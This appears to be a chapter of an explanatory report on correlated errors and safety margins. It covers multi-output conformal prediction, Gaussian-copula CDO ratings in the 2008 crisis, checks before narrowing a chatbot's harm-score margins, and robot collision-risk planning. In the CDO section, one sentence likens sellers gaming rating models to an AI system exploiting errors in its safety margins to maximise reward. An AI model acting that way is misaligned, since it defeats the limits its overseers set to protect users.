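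The empirical copula gave smaller regions than independence on seven of the eight datasets. On one with 16 outputs, the median volume was about 130 times smaller. Because volume multiplies 16 widths together, this corresponds to a fall of about 26% in the average width. Part of the reduction came from covering too few cases. Across the confidence levels tested on that dataset, coverage averaged 1.3 percentage points below the target with the empirical copula and 16.8 points above it under independence. On the remaining dataset, where the task is to predict where a piece of music comes from, the errors were close to independent and modelling their dependence gave no benefit.

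Sun and Yu (2022), in *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, corrected the shortfall by using half of the collected cases for the marginals and the other half for the copula. They proved that the resulting regions meet their coverage target even with a finite sample. Their tests compared the method with the union bound at a 90% coverage target. Region sizes are areas or volumes in each dataset's own units.

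| Forecast | Coverage, union bound | Coverage, copula | Size, union bound | Size, copula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving particles, low noise | 97.3% | 91.3% | 1.97 | 1.08 |
| Moving particles, high noise | 94.5% | 90.6% | 5.80 | 5.27 |
| Simulated drone | 91.6% | 90.0% | 32.18 | 17.12 |
| Daily COVID-19 cases | 95.4% | 90.5% | 610.2 | 408.6 |
| Road vehicles | 98.8% | 90.2% | 396.9 | 126.8 |

The gain was largest for road vehicles, where the copula reduced the area by 68%. The task was to predict a vehicle's position ten times a second for three seconds. The union bound divides the 10% error allowance equally among the 30 predictions, leaving 0.33% for each. This is stricter than necessary because a forecast that is wrong at one moment is usually still wrong a tenth of a second later. Sun and Yu show examples in which the union bound's region covers every lane of the road, so a car that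 had to avoid the whole region could hardly move.

The drone forecasts covered ten future positions, and the copula method's average volume was 47% smaller. Both methods' volumes varied widely between runs, so this percentage is less certain. The COVID-19 test had only 100 time series for calibration, and the copula method missed its coverage target in one of three trials. Sun and Yu recommend their method only when calibration data are plentiful.

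Like the box of worst cases described earlier, a rectangular region can waste space in its corners even with perfect margins. *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (2025) attributes the union bound's larger regions on a two-output dataset to this shape. The corners matter less for the chatbot because it has a separate limit for each score.

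More recent evidence suggests that a copula may be unnecessary when joint outcomes are easy to count. *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (Rousseau and Messoudi, 2026) starts with a separate margin for each output, then multiplies all the margins by a common factor, chosen from past cases so that all outputs fall within their margins at once often enough. In tests on 29 datasets with up to 16 outputs, the best version set each starting margin at the overall coverage target, such as 90%. A version that imitated the copula approach, by choosing starting margins that already covered 90% of cases jointly, gave no consistent improvement. Hou and Roald used much the same idea when they tuned a shared k for power networks.

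Those tests had targets of 90% and 95%, so even a few hundred cases contain plenty of failures. A designer who permits only a 0.1% risk per limit can't rely on counting failures and has to extrapolate from more ordinary errors using a copula family such as the Gaussian or Clayton. At a tau of 0.5, the Gaussian copula predicts about 1.7 joint failures in 10,000 replies and the Clayton copula about 7. If reviewers found four, that would be consistent with either.

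## Checking the extremes: the failure of credit models in 2008

Before 2008, banks and credit rating agencies used the Gaussian copula to estimate how many loans in a pool would default together. They had plenty of data from ordinary years and very little from bad ones, much like a designer who has found only four joint failures in 10,000 replies. Their estimates made large amounts of risky debt look almost perfectly safe. The copula was partly at fault, but the default rates and correlations that people put into it probably caused larger errors, and repackaging the debt magnified the errors.

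### Senior and first-loss tranches

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a security that pays its holders from a pool of loans or bonds. The seller divides it into tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order. The first-loss tranche, often called equity, starts losing money at the first default. The mezzanine tranche comes next, and the senior tranche loses nothing until the other two are worthless.

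Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, start with a pool of two bonds. Each bond has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. The first-loss tranche pays $1 only if both bonds survive, so its failure is an any-of failure. The senior tranche pays $1 unless both default, so its failure is an all-of failure. If the defaults are independent, the first-loss tranche fails 19% of the time and the senior tranche 1%. If the bonds always default together, both tranches fail 10% of the time. Assuming independence in that second case would therefore overstate the first-loss tranche's risk and understate the senior tranche's risk by a factor of ten.

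Real pools often hold a hundred loans or more, and a senior tranche fails when enough of them default, not only when all do. In *The Devil Is in the Tails*, Donnelly and Embrechts (2010) calculated expected losses for a pool of 125 bonds in which each of the three riskiest tranches absorbed three defaults. As the correlation rose, the expected loss fell on the riskiest of these tranches and rose on the safest. The expected loss on the middle tranche rose with correlation when each bond had a 1% chance of default, but fell when each had a 4% chance.

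### Li's method

Credit analysts borrowed the copula from life insurance. Actuaries had used copulas to price pensions for married couples, because one spouse's death can make the other's more likely. *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) reports that allowing for this lowered the value of such a pension by about 5% compared with treating the deaths as independent. David Li, an analyst with actuarial training, saw that he could model companies' defaults the way actuaries modeled spouses' deaths.

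The method of Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, has three steps.

1. For each company, estimate the probability of default by every future date. Li preferred to infer this marginal distribution from current bond prices, not from past defaults.
2. Join the marginal distributions with a Gaussian copula.
3. Simulate many sets of default times and average the payments that the contract would make.

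Li's method can give each pair of companies its own correlation, but most users gave every pair the same one. Donnelly and Embrechts write this common version as

Zᵢ = √ρ Z + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ,

where Z is the state of the economy, εᵢ is the private luck of company i, and all of these are independent standard normal variables. Company i defaults if Zᵢ falls below Φ⁻¹(p), where p is its overall chance of default. Once Z is known, the chance of default is

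Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ Z)/√(1 − ρ)).

For example, if p is 5% and ρ is 0.2, a company has a 3.3% chance of default in an average economy (Z = 0) and a 20% chance in a severe recession (Z = −2). MacKenzie and Spears trace this structure to the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek, who developed it between 1987 and 1991. Vasicek had almost no data on how companies' fortunes moved together and chose the most familiar form of correlation.

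One of Li's examples is a contract that pays $1 if any of five companies defaults within two years. It is worth 58 cents if the defaults are independent and 16 cents if they are perfectly correlated. Assuming independence when the defaults are perfectly correlated would therefore overvalue the contract by a factor of more than three.

### A hundred loans and one bad year

In a hypothetical pool of 100 loans of $1, each loan has a 5% chance of defaulting within a year and repaying nothing. The first-loss tranche absorbs the first five defaults, the mezzanine tranche the next 15 and the senior tranche the rest. The senior tranche therefore loses money only if more than 20 loans default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is about one in 50 million.

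Now suppose that each year has a 10% chance of being bad. Each loan has a 32% chance of default in a bad year and a 2% chance in any other year. The average chance of default is still 0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2%, or 5%. But a bad year has about 32 defaults, and almost always more than 20, so the chance of more than 20 defaults in any given year is now 9.9%.

| Tranche | Expected loss, independent defaults | Expected loss, with bad years |
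|---|---|---|
| First-loss (defaults 1–5) | $4.14 | $2.28 |
| Mezzanine (defaults 6–20) | $0.86 | $1.52 |
| Senior (defaults 21–100) | $0.00 | $1.20 |
| Whole pool | $5.00 | $5.00 |

An investor who assumed independence would overestimate the losses on the first-loss tranche by about 80% but underestimate the risk of the senior tranche, considering it riskless. Checking the average loss on the whole pool wouldn't reveal these errors.

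Past data might not reveal the shared cause either. Ten years of records have a 35% chance of containing no bad year, in which case defaults would look independent, with a rate of 2%. Adding loans to the sample doesn't help. All the loans in a given year share one economy, so a thousand loans followed for ten years still provide only ten observations of the shared cause.

### Ratings and results

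Rating agencies grade debt from AAA, the safest, downwards, and investors call anything below the BBB grades junk. According to Fitch figures reproduced by Coval and colleagues, a corporate bond rated AAA had a 0.19% chance of defaulting within ten years. Fewer than 1% of corporate bond issues were rated AAA, compared with about 60% of structured products such as CDOs.

In 2007, the rating agency Moody's downgraded 14% of the AAA tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and similar loans. Of 30 such tranches that the bank Merrill Lynch sold that year, 27 fell from AAA to junk. The US Senate subcommittee report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's eventually cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on mortgage securities and CDOs to junk.

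A downgrade isn't a default, so these percentages are not directly comparable with Fitch's 0.19%. The losses are harder to dispute. *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) lists losses on CDOs built from mortgage securities of $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at the insurer AIG, $26 billion at Merrill Lynch and $22 billion at UBS.

Coval and colleagues ran a simulation to test how easily a modest error could produce such results. Their pool had 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default over five years, and investors recovered half the value of any bond that defaulted. The first-loss tranche absorbed losses of up to 6% of the pool, the mezzanine tranche the next 6% and the senior tranche the remaining 88%. They then built a second CDO, known as a CDO-squared, from the mezzanine tranches of 40 such pools. The table gives the resulting ratings without plus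 and minus signs.

| Tranche | Baseline | Correlation 0.4 instead of 0.2 | Correlation 0.6 | Default chance 7.5% instead of 5% | Default chance 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezzanine | BBB | BB | B | B | CCC |
| Senior | AAA | A | BBB | AAA | A |
| CDO-squared, mezzanine | AAA | B | C | BBB | Below the scale |
| CDO-squared, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

Doubling the chance of default cut the expected payoff of the ordinary senior tranche by only 0.01%, but it halved that of the CDO-squared mezzanine tranche, which had started with the same AAA rating.

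The correlations published for this simulation seem to be √ρ, the weight on the shared economy, rather than the ρ in the formula above. The baseline gives the ordinary mezzanine tranche a 2.07% chance of a loss, and the formula gives about 2.1% if ρ is 0.04 but about 9% if ρ is 0.2. If so, moving from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the correlation between pairs of bonds from 0.04 to 0.36, so the error is ninefold rather than threefold. The contrast between ordinary and repackaged tranches doesn't depend on this, and it is just as clear when only the chance of default changes.

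### Separating the errors

We can use the 100 loans to see how much each kind of mistake matters. Suppose the model with bad years is correct. Its yes-or-no defaults have a correlation of 0.17, which a Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.44 reproduces.

| Model of the 100 loans | Chance of more than 20 defaults |
|---|---|
| Bad years (the truth) | 9.9% |
| Gaussian copula, everything else correct | 6% |
| Gaussian copula, with the 2% default rate of calm years | 1.6% |
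| Gaussian copula, with ρ set at 0.10 | 0.6% |
| Independence | 0.000002% |

**No tail dependence.** Choosing the wrong copula understates the risk by less than a factor of two here, but the error can grow for rarer events, as with the redundant structures in the previous section. Donnelly and Embrechts simulated 5,000 pairs of values from each of two copulas with nearly the same correlation. Both values were more than three standard deviations above average in one of the Gaussian pairs and five of the Gumbel pairs.

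In 2001 Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between mortgage securities of the same type, the figure it already used for companies in the same industry. MacKenzie and Spears say such figures were largely judgement because there was little data. Traders in corporate debt instead ran the model backwards to find the correlation ρ that matched each tranche's market price. Tranches of the same pool should have given the same ρ, but they gave different values, and on some days in 2005 and during the later crisis no value fitted. A model fitted to prices also reproduces any mistakes in them.

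**Wrong marginal distributions.** Securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) dated only from the 1990s, so their records covered a period of almost continuously rising house prices and only one mild recession. Coval and colleagues quote an investor's account of a call with Fitch in March 2007. Fitch said that its model assumed house prices would keep rising, and that the model would break down completely if prices fell by 1–2% a year for an extended period.

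By 2006, 55% of CDOs by value had other structured products in their pools, up from 2.6% in 1998. Pooling averages out the risks specific to each borrower and leaves mainly the risks they share, so pooling again diversifies much less. Repackaging also makes checking harder. Donnelly and Embrechts calculate that a CDO-squared with 150 tranches, each based on 150 bonds, requires a model of 22,500 bonds, some of which are probably counted twice.

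The companies that sold CDOs also paid for the ratings. The US Justice Department cites a 2003 letter in which Moody's called this an intrinsic conflict of interest. Sellers also learned to exploit the models. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding pools that would still earn large AAA tranches. High yields usually mean that investors see a risk, so this search favoured pools whose risks the rating model missed. An AI system trained to maximise reward within its safety margins can exploit errors in those margins in the same way.

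### How much blame the formula deserves

Salmon (2009) brought the case against Li's formula to the public in a magazine article, *Recipe for Disaster*. He called the formula instrumental in causing the losses and wrote that its users had largely ignored warnings about its limits.

Warnings came years before the crisis. Paul Embrechts pointed out the Gaussian copula's lack of tail dependence in a talk in New York in March 1999, and Li approached him in the coffee break to discuss using copulas for credit. Embrechts's *Multivariate Extremes, Geometry & the Financial Crisis* also lists a 2001 response to proposed banking rules among the early warnings. In May 2005, hedge funds lost heavily on trades in which gains on mezzanine tranches were supposed to offset losses on first-loss tranches, and the *Wall Street Journal* explained the model's limits on its front page. The US Financial Crisis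 Inquiry Commission rejected the suggestion that no one could have foreseen or prevented the crisis.

Donnelly and Embrechts use this history to defend mathematics, arguing that its misuse was at worst a partial cause. But they concede that the Gaussian model is too simple for the job, and believe many companies would have avoided AAA senior tranches if they had tested the prices with a Gumbel, Clayton or Student t copula.

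MacKenzie and Spears, drawing on 114 interviews, found that the trading desks using versions of Li's model lost heavily, but not enough to sink a global bank. The ruinous losses came from CDOs of mortgage securities. Rating agencies assessed these mostly with simpler Gaussian models that predated Li's paper, and one department rated the mortgage securities before another rated the CDO. The analysts interviewed knew the model's flaws but kept using it, partly because accountants and risk controllers used it too, and partly because a standard model let traders count a deal's expected profit towards the current year's bonus.

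Evidence from the ratings also counts against blaming the formula. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and found that the direct output of a rating agency's model was more accurate than the ratings the CDOs received. The Senate subcommittee's *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* does list inaccurate models among the causes of the bad ratings, but it also lists the pursuit of market share, pressure from investment banks, and too few staff and resources.

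This evidence removes most of the blame from Li's paper, but not from the wider practice of using a Gaussian copula with a modest correlation and default rates from good years. Replacing the copula but keeping those inputs would probably have left most of the error.

### Capital rules and credit for diversification

Regulators require banks to hold capital, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders suffer. Coval and colleagues point out that under the rules before the crisis, a bank needed only half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade ones. An overrated tranche therefore also reduced the capital a bank had to hold against losses.

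The Basel Committee's international rules still use Vasicek's Gaussian formula for ordinary loans, but banks can't choose the correlation. For most companies, the rules set ρ between 0.12 and 0.24 and require enough capital to cover the worst year in a thousand. For a company with a 5% chance of default, ρ is about 0.13 and the formula gives a default rate of about 28% in that year, close to the 32% in the example above. The requirement for one loan doesn't depend on the bank's other loans, so a bank can't lower it by claiming that its pool is unusually diverse.

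Under the standardised method in the Committee's 2019 rules for trading risks, a bank calculates its capital requirement with the prescribed correlations, with higher ones and with lower ones, and uses the largest result. A bank with its own approved model instead averages two figures, one that allows diversification between broad types of risk and one that doesn't.

Insurers in the European Union use the earlier formula for the standard deviation of a total to combine their capital requirements for separate risks, with correlations fixed by regulation. The correlation between market risk and life-insurance risk is set at 0.25. If each risk alone requires €100 million, the two together require €158 million, compared with €141 million if they were independent and €200 million with no credit for diversification. An insurer can use its own model of diversification only if its supervisor approves.

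### Three checks before narrowing a margin

A designer who narrows a chatbot's margins because its errors are correlated claims a similar kind of credit. In the previous section, a Gumbel copula with a Kendall's tau of 0.5 lowered k for thirteen harm limits from 2.74 to 2.28, with a total risk of 4%. The table shows what happens to each margin if part of that calculation is wrong.

| What is actually true | Total risk at k = 2.28 | Total risk at k = 2.74 |
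|---|---|---|
| Gumbel copula, as assumed | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| Gaussian copula with the same tau | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Independent errors | 13.7% | 3.9% |
| Gumbel copula, but standard deviations 20% larger | 10.0% | 4.0% |

The first check is to stress-test the common cause. For any-of failures, one danger is that the cause disappears. If the errors are correlated because the chatbot misreads slang, retraining it to understand slang may make them nearly independent, and the narrower margins would then allow more than three times the permitted risk. The cause may also get worse. Suppose every harm score comes out two standard deviations too low on 2% of requests, perhaps those in a language missing from the tests. At k = 2.28, each limit would fail on 39% of these requests, adding between 0.7 and 1.9 percentage points to the total risk.

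The designer also has to count correctly the occasions on which a shared cause could arise. Ten thousand replies from one version of a chatbot to one kind of user are like ten thousand loans in a single year, because the same cause can affect all of them. To show with 95% confidence that a shared cause arises on fewer than one occasion in a thousand, the designer needs about 3,000 independent occasions without it.

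The designer should then try different copulas and keep the margin that meets the target under every copula the data can't rule out. Donnelly and Embrechts recommend using several models together, including some in which extremes occur at the same time. For thirteen separate limits, the designer must also try copulas with less dependence, such as the Gaussian in the table.

The last check is to retest the marginal distributions on new data, especially data from unusual conditions. In the bottom row of the table, the designer has the dependence right but has underestimated each standard deviation, and the total risk reaches 10%. The wider margin would have kept the risk at 4% because its apparent excess compensated for the underestimates. Removing that excess safely requires better evidence about each score as well as about how the scores are related.

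If the designer can rule out independence and has confirmed the standard deviations, but can't tell whether the copula is Gumbel or Gaussian, a k of about 2.47 keeps the total risk at 4%. If independence remains possible, k has to be 2.73, and the designer gains almost nothing by citing dependence.

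## Planning a robot's path under a collision limit

In most of the cases so far, allowing for correlation changed each margin by only a fraction of a standard deviation. A robot planning a path has far more limits, because it has to avoid obstacles at every point along the way, and its position errors at neighbouring points are almost identical. Planners that ignore this correlation can overestimate the risk of a collision more than twentyfold, which is the clearest measured case of excess caution.

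### Combining the risk at each point

A planner usually treats a path as a list of waypoints, estimates the probability pᵢ that the robot will hit something at each one, and combines these n probabilities into a single risk for the whole path. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, sort most earlier methods into two groups. The additive approach uses the union bound, p₁ + … + pₙ, and the multiplicative approach uses the formula for independent failures, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

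*Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (Schmerling and Pavone, 2016) points out that collisions at different waypoints are generally neither mutually exclusive, as the first approach treats them, nor independent, as the second does. A drone that is 20 centimetres left of its path at one moment will still be about 20 centimetres left of it a tenth of a second later.

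A simple model of the drone's sideways error e is

eₜ₊₁ = a eₜ + wₜ,

where a is the fraction of the error that remains after the controller's correction and wₜ is a fresh disturbance. If a is 0.98, the errors at neighbouring waypoints settle to a correlation of 0.98, while errors 100 waypoints apart have a correlation of only 0.13. Suppose two neighbouring waypoints each carry a 1% risk. With normal errors, the drone is in the obstacle at both points about 0.79% of the time, so the chance of a collision at either is about 1.21%. Addition gives 2% and the multiplicative approach 1.99%.

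The discrepancy grows with the number of waypoints. In the extreme case, a drone flying alongside a wall has the same sideways error from start to finish and a 1% risk of collision at every waypoint. The error would make it hit the wall at every waypoint or at none, so the true risk for the whole flight is 1% however many waypoints the planner uses.

| Waypoints | True risk | Addition | Multiplication |
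|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 100% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1,000% | 99.996% |

Janson and colleagues prove that this happens on any fixed path if the errors are normal. A normal distribution gives some probability to every position, so there is a number ε above zero such that the risk at every point on the path is at least ε. With n waypoints,

p₁ + … + pₙ ≥ nε, and 1 − (1 − p₁)…(1 − pₙ) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

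As n grows, the first expression tends to infinity and the second to 1, regardless of the true risk. A planner with enough waypoints would therefore reject every path. This also happens when errors have a fixed maximum size, as long as some stretch of the path has a risk above zero.

Using fewer waypoints doesn't reliably fix this, because the robot may hit something between them. Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023), in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*, simulated a disc-shaped robot passing a round obstacle whose position was uncertain. The sum of the collision probabilities at the waypoints depends on how many waypoints are used, which has no bearing on the actual danger. With 25, the sum could fall below the simulated risk, and with many more it implied a certain collision even on the safest path.

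Independence is sometimes the right assumption. Paiola and colleagues give the example of a mine where rocks keep falling, so surviving one moment barely changes the robot's chance of surviving the next. At the other extreme, a pillar never moves but the robot doesn't know exactly where it is, so the same position error applies to the whole path.

### An estimate of 22.67% for a risk of 1.01%

Janson and colleagues measured the overestimate in simulated obstacle courses. Each path had to keep the risk of collision to 1%, and a controller steered the robot back whenever it drifted. They compared addition and multiplication with a third, conditional method from earlier work, which calculates the risk at each waypoint given that the robot safely passed the previous one. The table gives averages over 400 runs for two of the five test problems.

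| Robot | True risk | Addition | Multiplication | Conditional method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, controller sets the speed | 1.01% | 22.67% | 20.35% | 2.04% |
| Three dimensions, controller sets the acceleration | 0.66% | 12.26% | 11.68% | 0.59% |

Replacing the union bound with an assumption of independence would hardly help, because the two give similar answers, as they did for a chatbot's harm limits. Neither accounts for the overlap in collision risk between neighbouring waypoints.

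The conditional method accounts for much of that overlap and is far more accurate. But it approximates the robot's position after each safe step with a normal distribution, and it ignores collisions between waypoints. Unlike addition, it can understate the risk even at the waypoints themselves. Its estimate was slightly too low in the second problem and too high by a factor of five or more in other examples.

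The crude methods are still useful for comparing paths, since a path with a higher sum is usually riskier. They fail when a designer compares the sum with a fixed limit such as 1%.

### Simulating whole paths

Janson and colleagues propose a planner, Monte Carlo Motion Planning, that simulates the robot following the entire path many times and counts the runs that end in a collision. Each simulated robot carries its error from one moment to the next, so the planner needs no separate model of the dependence between waypoints.

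1. Enlarge all the obstacles by some amount and find the best path around them, ignoring uncertainty.
2. Simulate the robot following that path among the obstacles at their real size, and estimate the risk of collision.
3. If the risk is above the target, enlarge the obstacles further. If it is below, enlarge them less.
4. Repeat, halving the range of possible enlargements each time, until the risk is close to the target.

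Estimating a 1% risk to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 38,000 simulated runs if the planner simply counts collisions, and it has to estimate the risk for several paths. Janson and colleagues reduced the work in two ways. They used importance sampling, which meant pushing the simulated robots towards the obstacles so that collisions became common, then weighting each run to correct for the push. They also used the additive estimate to reduce the variance. Its level is wrong, but it had a correlation of around 0.8 with actual collisions, so subtracting the variation it predicts leaves 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of the variance. The planner then needed only about 2,000 to 3,000 simulated runs in total and took roughly 5 to 15 seconds on a single processor, excluding preparation that it could do in advance.

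That version handled only linear motion. Schmerling and Pavone extended the approach to a simulated aeroplane with a realistic shape and non-linear motion. For a 13-second flight, they estimated a collision risk of 0.4%, with a confidence interval, from fewer than 500 runs and in under two seconds.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, object that simulated estimates of collision risk vary from one set of random draws to the next. An estimate can fall below the true risk, and an unlucky draw can make a previously acceptable path unacceptable, which may stop an optimiser from settling on a plan. They instead cover each vehicle with circles and calculate an estimate that is never below the true risk. However, this estimate applies to a single instant, and the method doesn't specify how to combine the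 risks from different instants.

A designer who wants a guarantee for the whole path can bound the total collision risk by accounting for the overlap between the risks at pairs of waypoints. Structural engineers use similar bounds. Patil and Tanaka (2021), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, tested several of these bounds on 100 paths through random obstacles. The simplest adds up the risks at each waypoint, then subtracts the probability of a collision at both a waypoint and the next one, for each consecutive pair. Hunter's bound subtracts the overlaps for the best set of pairs instead.

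| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 40.59 | 0.01 |
| Subtracting overlaps between neighbours | 10.25 | 0.18 |
| Hunter's bound | 8.63 | 2.41 |
| 100,000 simulated runs (the reference) | – | 46.83 |

The paths in this test avoided obstacles only if the robot followed them exactly, so many were very risky. The errors would be smaller in absolute terms on safer paths. The simulation also did not use importance sampling.

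These bounds also worsen as waypoints get closer together, but more slowly than simple addition does. In the earlier model with a = 0.98 and a 1% risk at each of 100 waypoints, adding the risks gives 100%, while subtracting the overlaps between neighbours gives about 22%. Doubling the number of waypoints along the same path doubles the sum but raises the bound with overlaps subtracted only to about 31%.

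*A Multimodal Stochastic Planning Approach for Navigation and Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) judges whole paths, counting a simulated path as a collision if the robots come too close at any step. It accepts a path if the risk is low enough under at least one plan the other robot might follow, so an accepted path is safe only if the other robot follows such a plan. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) saves time by drawing one set of random positions per time step and reusing it for every candidate path. It allows for correlated errors in the robot's estimate of its own position within a time step, which is different from dependence between steps.

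*U-OBCA* (2026), a vehicle planner, still limits collision risk separately for each obstacle at each time step. This avoids adding the risks into an inflated total, but it doesn't limit the actual risk over the whole path, which could reach 30% with one obstacle and a 1% risk at each of 30 time steps.

Adding failure probabilities is still exact when the failures are mutually exclusive, as with the drone between two trees. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) applies this to a branching tree of possible futures. For example, another car at a junction may turn left, turn right or go straight on, and a planner can weight the risk in each case by its probability and add the results without overstating the total risk.

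### What the overestimate costs

Janson and colleagues say that even a twentyfold error in probability may lengthen the path very little. The tails of a normal distribution thin out so quickly that a little extra distance from an obstacle greatly reduces the risk. Going from a 0.1% risk to 0.01% takes only about 20% more distance.

If the drone beside the wall has a constant sideways error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, it has to stay 23 centimetres from the wall to keep the collision risk to 1%. A planner that adds the risks at 100 waypoints allows only 0.01% at each, so it keeps the drone 37 centimetres away. This planner overestimates the risk a hundredfold, which adds 14 centimetres to the distance. The extra distance would be larger if the errors had heavier tails.

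The extra distance is a much bigger problem if it closes off a route. Suppose the drone is 50 centimetres wide and has to fly between two long hedges 1.2 metres apart. If it flies down the middle, it has 35 centimetres to spare on each side, or 3.5 standard deviations, and the true risk of hitting either hedge is about 0.05%. Adding up the risk at 100 waypoints gives 4.7%. With a 1% limit, the planner rejects the route even though its true risk is about a twentieth of the limit, and the drone has to go around the hedges or stay where it is.

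In one of Janson and colleagues' obstacle courses, the best path switched among three routes as the permitted risk varied between 1% and 20%. Overestimating the collision risk by as much as they measured could therefore send a robot along a different route.

Planners can also underestimate the risk. Paiola and colleagues proposed a quick formula that doesn't depend on the number of waypoints. When they used it to plan paths with a permitted risk of 20%, it always underestimated the simulated risk, and some of the paths exceeded the limit. Addition was less accurate on average, but it mostly overestimated the risk.

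### Why robots freeze in crowds

A robot can also run out of acceptable paths because of how it predicts people's movements. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the freezing robot problem in 2010. Trautman and Patel explain in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (2020) that if a planner models people's movements as independent of the robot's, the robot stops or makes needless and possibly unsafe evasive moves as the crowd gets denser.

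Planning is difficult partly because predictions get less certain further into the future. If the standard deviation of a person's predicted position grows by 0.3 metres a second, a margin of two standard deviations on each side rules out a strip 6 metres wide after five seconds, and a few people are then enough to block a room.

Better prediction seems the obvious solution, and several researchers tried it, but it isn't enough. Let J be the cost of a path, including the danger of a collision. Then

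E[min J] ≤ min E[J].

On the left side, the robot chooses its path after learning exactly where everyone will go, so on average it does at least as well as on the right side, where it has to choose beforehand. Trautman and Patel repeat the argument that in a dense crowd even the left side can be too high, because people walking close together leave no gap for a robot they haven't noticed. Real pedestrians get through such crowds because others make room for them.

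The solution that Trautman and Krause proposed, called interacting Gaussian processes, treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. The model starts with a separate prediction for the robot's path r and each person's path f₁, …, fₙ, and then multiplies them by an interaction term ψ:

p(r, f₁, …, fₙ | data) ∝ ψ(r, f₁, …, fₙ) × p(r | data) × p(f₁ | data) × … × p(fₙ | data).

For every pair of paths and every moment, ψ contains a factor

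1 − α exp(−d/(2h²)),

where d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room they keep and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. If α is 0.99 and 2h² is half a metre, the factor is 0.01 when the two would be in the same spot, 0.64 when they are half a metre apart and 0.98 at 2 metres. Combinations of paths that nearly collide therefore become very unlikely. The planner looks for the most probable combination, takes the robot's first step in it, observes the crowd and starts again. In that combination people may shift slightly to let the robot through, so a path can exist where separate predictions left none.

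### 488 runs through a cafeteria

Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs in which a wheeled robot had to travel 6 metres through the diners. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, and the researchers counted that run as unsafe.

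One planner predicted each person's movement separately. The other two used the joint model, and one also accounted for the different food counters a person might be heading to. The planners faced crowds of different densities, so the last column reweights the results to match the first planner's mix of densities.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate predictions | 126 | 63% | 63% |
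| Joint model | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Joint model with destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

Trautman and colleagues report that the best joint planner was more than three times as safe as the separate one. After reweighting, the improvement is closer to twofold, though that figure relies on very few runs in the densest crowds. An operator walked within a few metres of the robot on every run, which probably affected how people behaved.

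The separate planner was both too cautious and less safe. It had trouble finding safe paths through the crowd, so it often sent the robot creeping along the walls, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid a collision. A fourth, simpler planner moved only when the way ahead was clear. It was always safe, but it stopped making progress above about 0.55 people per square metre.

Above 0.8 people per square metre, when diners stood almost shoulder to shoulder, every autonomous planner failed consistently, including the one that used the joint model. The 2013 paper describes the best planner as comparable with a human driving the robot by remote control at densities near 1 person per square metre. The 2015 journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, lowers that figure to 0.8.

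### Interaction is not correlation

The planner overestimates path risk because it treats the collision risk at each waypoint as independent, even though a position error carries over from one waypoint to the next. The robot freezes in the crowd for a related reason. Its planner predicts people's movements separately from the robot's, without accounting for how people change their movements in response to the robot.

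If the drone knew its position exactly, adding up the risks at each waypoint would no longer overstate the total collision risk. The robot in the crowd could still freeze even if it predicted everyone's movements exactly, because there may be no gap for it to move through. Trautman (2013) similarly concludes in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that uncertainty about individual people has little to do with freezing.

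A copula wouldn't fix the crowd model either. It links the separate predictions without changing them, and those predictions leave out the robot, so they are wrong for anyone who makes way for it. Recordings made without a robot would show how people avoid one another, but not how they react to a machine. The frozen robot is therefore weak evidence that correlated errors make safety margins too wide, though it does show that a wrong prediction can also cause excess caution.

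### When people don't make way

The main objection to the joint model is that people may not cooperate. Trautman and Krause themselves rejected a simpler model in which everyone gives way to whatever path the robot chooses. They warned that it would make the robot aggressive and potentially dangerous, because it assumes the robot can control the crowd. In the joint model the robot also gives way, but its plan still depends on other people doing the same.

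They can do so only if they notice the robot. The first version in the cafeteria was a camera and a laptop on a low base, and diners hardly noticed it when there were more than 0.3 people per square metre. The researchers had to give it a roughly human-shaped body, a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

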